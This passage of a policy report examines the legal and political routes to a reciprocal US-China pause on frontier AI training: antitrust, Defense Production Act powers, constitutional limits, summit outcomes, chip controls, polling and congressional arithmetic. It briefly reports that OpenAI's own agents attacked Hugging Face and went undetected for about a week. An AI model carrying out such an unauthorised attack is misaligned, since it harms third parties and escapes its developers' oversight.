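Courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits. They treat joint technical standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, so they would probably uphold an agreement by six companies to run the same safety tests. An agreement not to train any model using more than 10^26 operations for six months looks much more like a limit on output, although its supporters would call it a safety standard.

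AI companies that agreed to slow development could not rely on good intentions as an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. Unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, an AI slowdown would aim to gain time for safety work, but both involve competitors agreeing to introduce new technology later than they otherwise would.

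Companies face much less antitrust risk when each decides separately whether to delay a training run. If Anthropic delays a run and OpenAI then decides on its own to do the same, they have made no agreement. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a limit that would bind them all. The risk arises when one company makes its delay conditional on a rival's promise.

There are three main ways around the problem. The easiest to request is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge companies' proposed plan. During the pandemic, the department promised answers within about a week. But the letter reflects only the department's current intentions, and doesn't stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing. The administration would also have to change its mind, since it supported Sacks when he refused a waiver in September.

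A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies stronger protection, because those that keep to it have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The president must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence, and officials then work out the agreement with the companies. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, must find that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in August 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries.

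Section 708 is permanent, so it does not depend on the renewals that the act's other powers need. Administrations have used it to speed up supplies, but it covers agreements that help "provide for the national defense", which could include an agreement to slow AI development. It is probably the best legal tool for a president who wants a joint slowdown without waiting for Congress. Joining would still be voluntary, and if one large developer refused, the others might too.

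Third, Congress could write an antitrust exemption. A 2006 pandemic law created a small one for companies developing vaccines and similar products, subject to the attorney general's approval. If Congress instead limited training directly, companies would not need to agree with one another, so antitrust law would not be an obstacle.

### Constitutional objections

The main objection to a president acting alone comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Congress had earlier considered and rejected giving presidents that kind of authority. A president who ordered laboratories to stop training without the support of a statute would face the same objection.

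The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that a president could declare a national emergency now, partly to work out when a pause should take effect. It adds that the Constitution permits a form of nationalisation and may even require it if private companies gain the capacity to wage war. That may be a good argument for Congress to act, but a declaration under the National Emergencies Act only activates powers that Congress has written into other laws, and none of those clearly lets a president close a laboratory. A court might allow the president more power during an attack by an AI system than before one.

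Developers would also invoke freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. Rozenshtein says it is unsettled whether training decisions are protected too. If they are, an order blocking a release because of what the model might output would look like censorship before publication, which courts hardly ever allow. The federal government, like a state, would find a limit based on computing power easier to defend. It would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The statute from Congress helped a great deal in that case, since Trump had failed to restrict the same app through IEEPA in 2020.

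The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. A company that had spent billions on an unfinished model would probably ask for compensation, but precedent favours the government. In 1942 the government closed gold mines that were not essential to the war to free miners and equipment for other work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. In 2002 the court decided that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A temporary pause would therefore be fairly safe from such a claim, while an order to destroy a finished model would be much riskier.

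The same amendment guarantees due process, which normally means notice and a chance to answer before the government takes something away, or soon afterwards in an emergency. The June letter gave Anthropic neither a reason nor a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would require both for its emergency orders. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had asked for similar protection against arbitrary decisions.

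## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI and what they have left out

The US and Chinese governments have been discussing AI since May 2024, although American officials who oppose slowing its development usually cite China as a reason. The two governments have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should have a channel for handling serious AI incidents. Neither has announced any limit on the models its companies may train or release, and Washington has not said it ever proposed one.

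### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first official US-China talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. US officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls.

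The first real agreement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently, but they did not define what that would rule out. Washington had already promised to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so it gave up nothing and gained a public statement of the same principle from China.

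Trump discussed AI with Xi again during his state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The mood beforehand was poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The visit produced new channels for consultation on AI, but no agreement to limit it. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, calls the promise of these channels uncertain. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and said that the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

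### The September summit

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced more specific results. Both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. The White House published its version on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

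The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing had said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and Beijing's statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The name itself matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful when only one government describes what both accepted.

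Berkowitz pointed out that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The US government also might not know what an American company's AI agents have done. In this respect the channel differs from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared it, because each government then knew where its own missiles were. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents about a week after the attack ended, and no federal law requires companies to report such incidents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had found out and chosen to tell officials.

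Xi said in his opening remarks that AI must always remain "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave things as they were. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because both had also "professed the value of AI for global competition".

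### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, negotiated the incident channel and has become the administration's main voice on the talks. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

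He did not commit to limiting the technology's development, according to the World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. The two countries were expected to exchange testing practices but had not agreed to do so. They may also have less to exchange than that expectation suggests, because government testing is voluntary in the United States and China's mandatory assessments have little to do with the dangers that worry supporters of a pause.

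Still, an exchange on testing could be useful groundwork. If the two governments wanted to pause development until models were safe, they would need a similar understanding of what safety tests show, and neither currently has an agreed test for loss of control.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China published its account of the meeting the same evening. The United States had not yet published one when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The American version therefore comes mainly from what Bessent and Trump told journalists over the next few days.

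| Subject | What American officials said | Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Bessent: a human must be involved in any major military operation | No mention |
| Human control in general | Bessent, before the summit: human judgment should stay in command | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Joint rules | Trump: "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Xi: the countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks |
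| Chips | Bessent: Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China may buy | No mention of chips; Xi asks both sides to address each other's economic concerns |
| Slowing development | Nothing announced | No mention |

The readout from Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes an action plan for the overall relationship as agreed by both sides, but on AI it gives only Xi's view of what they should do. The readout does not contradict Bessent, and a government may leave a military understanding out of a short public summary. But in 2024 both governments confirmed the nuclear statement in writing, which makes it a firmer commitment than the one Bessent described on television.

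Bessent also gave two versions of the military understanding. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "SI" here means AI in general, not superintelligence. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second might let the drone choose its own targets once a human had launched the operation.

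Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Its limits could matter soon, because on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in American warfare, but Congress has not passed them.

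Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. Frudd reported that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt to frontier training would probably fail that condition, since investors have valued AI companies on the assumption that their models will keep improving. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, uses the phrase "minimum guardrails", which does not appear in Bessent's or Trump's reported remarks or in the Chinese readout. The summary is weak evidence of anything beyond Trump's own remarks.

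The leaders could agree on a text when they wanted one. According to Global Times, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released a joint declaration the same day saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising dialogue on nuclear risks.

### The refusal of global rules

The administration has been much more hostile to worldwide rules than to talks with Beijing. In September 2025 Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump told the other APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He then went further than Kratsios, saying the United States opposed "any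 form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [super intelligence]".

Kratsios objected to handing authority to an international body. A pause agreed between Washington and Beijing would not require that, although the two governments might want neutral inspectors to check it. Trump's second phrase, "anything to control or stifle", would exclude any pause if he meant it literally, but he probably did not, because he announced joint guardrails with Xi the next day. He seems willing to accept light rules that he negotiates himself with the only country he regards as a serious competitor.

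### Chip sales and chip controls

During these talks, Washington was deciding how much computing power China could buy, and at first it moved towards selling more. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. Under this rule, from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, officials would judge licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them.

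The Federal Register sets out the conditions on the sales. A seller's shipments of a chip, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers for use in the United States. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

By 11 May, two days before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped to China by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s there. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chip industry. According to KJZZ, Trump made a similar point about limits on sales: "if we're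 not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

The approvals alone are weak evidence of how much computing power China gained, but they show that six months before the autumn's talk of guardrails, the administration was willing to sell China more than enough chips to train frontier models.

In November, by contrast, the administration tightened its controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to chips on 15 November and filed it the next day. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such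 customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

The rule's threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full rated speed, 750 chips would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the Sanders-Casar bill would stop American companies from training. Chinese companies could still rent below the threshold at several unconnected sites, though splitting one training run between them is difficult. The rule amounts to a rough limit on the frontier models China can train on rented American chips, and the United States accepts no limit in return.

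The officials running the talks also produced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the government, and notes that Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules. Lutnick, who runs Commerce, has favoured chip sales. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

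China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. On 23 November the US Commerce Department nevertheless added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

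Congress may make the restrictions harder to undo. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers from both parties want to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill, and that one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. If it became law, a president who wanted to offer China chips in return for a pause would have to ask Congress first.

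### How officials reconcile the talks with the race

Asked on CNBC how the United States could cooperate with China while trying to beat it, Bessent said the question had two "very different" parts. One was the race, in which "we must stay ahead". The other was the agreement on human involvement in military operations, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

Bessent also argued that attacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Frudd quotes him as making the first claim about "any SI-based attack that you see". Taken literally, that is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Bessent may have meant only attacks by hostile governments or criminals, and his argument is stronger for those.

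His separation of the two subjects works for the military understanding because requiring a human to approve a major operation does not affect who builds the best model. It cannot work for a pause, which would limit the race itself. If the administration discusses only matters unrelated to competition, a reciprocal limit on development will stay off the agenda however well the dialogue goes.

### What Washington accepts on reciprocal terms

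None of the AI terms that the United States has accepted, or says it expects, restricts what a company may train or includes a published way to check compliance. Most would also do the United States little harm if China violated them.

| Term | What the United States has to do | What it loses if China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Continue its existing policy | Little, since it wants human control anyway |
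| Warnings of serious AI incidents | Inform China about incidents nobody has yet defined | Some information, with none in return |
| Exchange of testing practices (expected) | Share methods | Possibly some technical knowledge |
| Human involvement in major military action | Unclear until someone defines "major" | Possibly speed in combat |
| A pause on frontier training (not proposed) | Stop its leading companies | Some or all of its lead |

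Each government has its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so it would probably do so even without the other's promise. An AI pause is different, because a side that kept its word would fall behind if the other did not. The military understanding falls between these cases. An army that waits for a human decision could be slower than one that does not, so each side has a reason to cheat if the rule covers individual targets as well as whole operations. If the two governments ever define "major" and agree how to monitor compliance, they will have dealt with a small version of the problem that a pause poses.

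Washington has accepted more demanding reciprocal terms on trade than on AI. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The two countries have also negotiated tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's imports, but had not announced a start date for the cuts when the Shenzhen summit ended. Each country can check at its own ports whether the other is keeping these promises, and can quickly restore its tariffs or controls if it is not, but port checks would not show whether a training run had begun in the other country.

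## What voters, donors and AI workers want

A president who agreed to a pause with China would also have to defend it at home. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but support for a halt ranges from about a fifth to about two-thirds, depending on what alternative the pollster offers. No pollster appears to have published results on whether Americans would back a pause that China also observed. A few candidates who want to stop some AI development won seats in November 2026, but the election is weak evidence of how many voters agree with them.

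### Polls on slowing down

In July 2023, four months after the open letter, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that favours a cautious approach. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes another survey that year, in which 49% thought the pace was too fast, 30% thought it was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. Some of the gap between 72% and 49% probably arose because the second survey let people say the pace was fine.

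Poll results varied as much in 2026. In an April poll by the London firm Public First for POLITICO, 44% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly. The figure was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). An AP-NORC poll published in October found 64% saying "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with only about half of Republicans.

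Two September polls asked directly about a slowdown, days after Amodei's first essay. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% of 1,277 adults thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A YouGov poll of 2,051 adults for CBS found that most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The majority view is much closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's.

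### Polls on a halt

Groups that advocate caution on AI have sponsored several of the polls on a halt. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey in October 2025 in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. The AI Policy Institute asked about a ban in January 2025, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, and again in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

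In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress polled on the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Common Dreams. POLITICO polled on a pause the same month, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results broken down by how respondents voted in 2024.

| Poll | Sample | The choice | For a halt | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 people | Ban more powerful AI, or have no regulation | 48% | 18% |
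| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same poll | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar pause and ban | 68% | 25% |
| Public First for POLITICO, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause more advanced models, or continue | 48% | 31% |

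In the June poll, support for the same ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. The AI Policy Institute itself concludes that voters were rejecting unregulated AI more than asking for a ban. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That figure probably overstates support for a strict rule, because people tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they are offered no alternative.

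POLITICO's poll question paired a pause with the argument that AI was already advanced enough, and the other option with the promise of great benefits to humanity, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for a pause was between 45% and 51% in each of the six countries polled.

Americans divided more by party on a pause than they had on the January 2025 ban, which 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred to no regulation. POLITICO found that 58% of voters on the left wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue. Trump's voters split 44% to 40%, a difference within the margin of error. In the Data for Progress poll, though, 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar bill.

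Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote in Townhall (2026) that a September poll had found that a majority, including Trump voters, supported an immediate halt to superintelligence development. He did not name the poll. The Data for Progress result comes closest to his description, though it tested support for a whole bill that included a new federal agency. POLITICO's result does not match it, because a pause lacked majority support both overall and among Trump voters.

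### What happens when the question mentions China

Competition with China weakens public caution about AI, but most polls still find that a majority favors caution. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China", and eight in ten chose the careful approach (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping the American lead, and 23% put the lead first. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) posed the same trade-off in April and found that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

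These questions contrast speed with care, and few people object to care. Respondents are not told that American companies would stop while Chinese ones continued. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, found that the share of respondents who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. In a POLITICO poll, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

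Trump says the United States leads in AI by a lot, but the Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was. A third were unsure. People who believe China is ahead may think a mutual freeze would lock in a Chinese lead, even if it would preserve an American one.

Four other surveys come near the question of a reciprocal pause:

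- In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 people how the United States should use its advantage. Half wanted to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, and 23% wanted to outpace China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.
- In August 2025 the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported majorities in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.
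- In May 2026 voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence.
- America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

The last two results suggest that a president would find it harder to win Republican support for an agreement with China than for domestic safety rules. But distrust of Beijing is a reason to demand inspections as well as to refuse a deal. A useful poll would ask comparable groups about a pause by the United States alone, one China had promised to match, and one inspectors could check.

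### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

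William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in the same state, would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, also won a House seat, but his programme consists of transparency rules, independently verified standards and fines.

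The exit poll does not show how many voters shared Lawrence's view, because it asked about AI and data centres together and measured how much they mattered to voters, not what voters wanted done. A voter angry about electricity prices and one afraid of extinction would both have counted towards the 56%. People also rate a subject as more important when a poll asks about it by name. Between 29 May and 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack, a survey of 3,008 registered voters found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Public concern may well have grown over the summer, but the two polls measured it too differently to show by how much.

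Local measures are even weaker evidence of support for a pause or cap. A company can satisfy voters who object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on power bills by training the same model in another county. But the AI Policy Institute's June poll suggests that some opposition has more to do with AI itself. Given a choice between local data centres with no AI-specific rules and no local data centres, 57% chose none and 21% chose the unregulated centres. Support for having none fell to 38% when the centres came with safety rules and job protections, so some of these opponents preferred rules to a halt.

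Worrying about jobs does not necessarily mean supporting a pause. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he mainly feared losing his work to self-driving trucks. A halt to training larger models might do little to stop those trucks.

### Campaign money

The largest industry-funded committee, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate its spending with candidates. It wants a single national AI policy instead of state rules, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.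 Public First Action is unrelated to POLITICO's pollster.

Those were only the initial sums. POLITICO's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reported that by spring, committees tied to AI and cryptocurrency were putting millions of dollars into competitive races, and that candidates who accepted their help risked being associated with unpopular industries.

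Donors in the midterms were split over whether and how to regulate AI companies, and neither side was funding a pause. Amodei opposes a pause, while Brockman has since co-written OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. A donor's side is therefore a poor guide to how the donor would respond to a proposed halt.

### Workers, unions, churches and Trump's supporters

AI workers have organised mainly around the July staff letter, which asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate halt. Unions have focused on jobs and on preserving state protections. The Teamsters have pressed states to require human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks, and the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, has opposed federal preemption. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose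 a catastrophic risk. In this respect it goes further than many unions.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban, though his signature does not commit the Catholic Church. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Bannon, once a senior Trump adviser, headlined a Washington forum with Sanders in mid-September 2026 (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

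Bannon wants tighter restrictions on AI than many Trump voters do. But only 13% of Trump voters want the government to stay out of regulating AI, and they split 42% to 42% on whether its benefits outweigh its risks, according to POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026).

Thayer represents a different strand of the movement. He praises the White House Accord for avoiding a "complete stalling" of development, but wants a second accord under which companies would spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving customers. He cites an estimate that they now spend less than 40% on that. If total computing power stayed the same, the share left for training and research would fall from more than 60% to 25% at most, a severe slowdown. Growth in computing power would soften the slowdown over time. Thayer also assumes that evaluators under the first accord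 could check compliance, although that accord requires them only to assess companies' controls.

### Whether pressure has moved officials

Trump began speaking more warmly about guardrails within a week of the election. The timing suggests the result influenced him, but he has not said so, and he still opposes slowing down.

In Congress, voters' complaints about electricity have had a clearer effect than their fears about AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would direct federal regulators to protect household customers from costs linked to data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. On AI safety, members have mostly set up forums for discussion. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

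Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had called for the country to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place and supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on the joint committee.

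Public opinion gives neither party a strong reason to go further. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Democrats have therefore gained little so far from his unpopularity on AI, and a party that adopted a halt could not be sure that voters who say AI is moving too fast would reward it.

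## Three routes to a reciprocal pause

The United States could take any of three routes to a pause that depends on China pausing too. The president could reach an understanding with Xi and carry it out with the powers he already has. Congress could pass a law that stops American training for as long as Chinese companies stop too. Or the two governments could sign an agreement, which the president would submit to the Senate or to both chambers for approval. Nobody in the administration has publicly proposed any of these.

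The November results determine how much Republican help each route needs. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. That is short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and further short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

| Form | Votes required | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
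|---|---|---|
| Understanding between the two leaders | None | None |
| Law that the president signs | A majority of each chamber, and 60 senators to end debate | 4 senators |
| Law passed over a veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | 11 senators and up to 31 representatives |
| International agreement approved by statute | The same as a law that the president signs | 4 senators |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | 11 senators |

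The last column overstates support for a pause, because some Democrats would vote against one. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the party's most developed AI bill with Republican backing, would let frontier training continue.

### An understanding between the leaders

Trump and Xi would begin by announcing, together or in parallel statements, that no company in either country would train a model above a named threshold for a fixed period. They may be able to do so at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which The Straits Times listed as their fourth meeting this year. Trump would then have to get American companies to stop. His best tool would be a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from antitrust claims, backed by the threat of export controls. The two governments would exchange evidence that their companies had stopped and decide at the end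 of the period whether to renew.

Trump would not need a vote in Congress for any of this. A 2022 change in the law requires the State Department to send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments, so members would at least see a written understanding. An unwritten one is easier to keep vague. The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the November talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A pause would have to be written down, because companies would need to know the threshold and the dates.

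American presidents have twice halted a dangerous line of research without Congress. On 17 October 2014 the Obama White House paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. The pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS, according to the health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Officials also asked scientists without federal money to "voluntarily pause" such work, Newsday reported. The pause was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. That took until December 2017, when the first Trump administration lifted the pause.

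Trump imposed a halt of his own on 5 May 2025. In his order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, he warned that unrestricted gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality". He told agencies to end federal funding for it in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend federally funded work at home at least until his science office completed a stricter policy, which he wanted within 120 days. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

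Two days after Trump signed the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped accepting new grant applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 18 June, the NIH gave institutions until 30 June to review their research and report any dangerous projects (Elliott, 2025).

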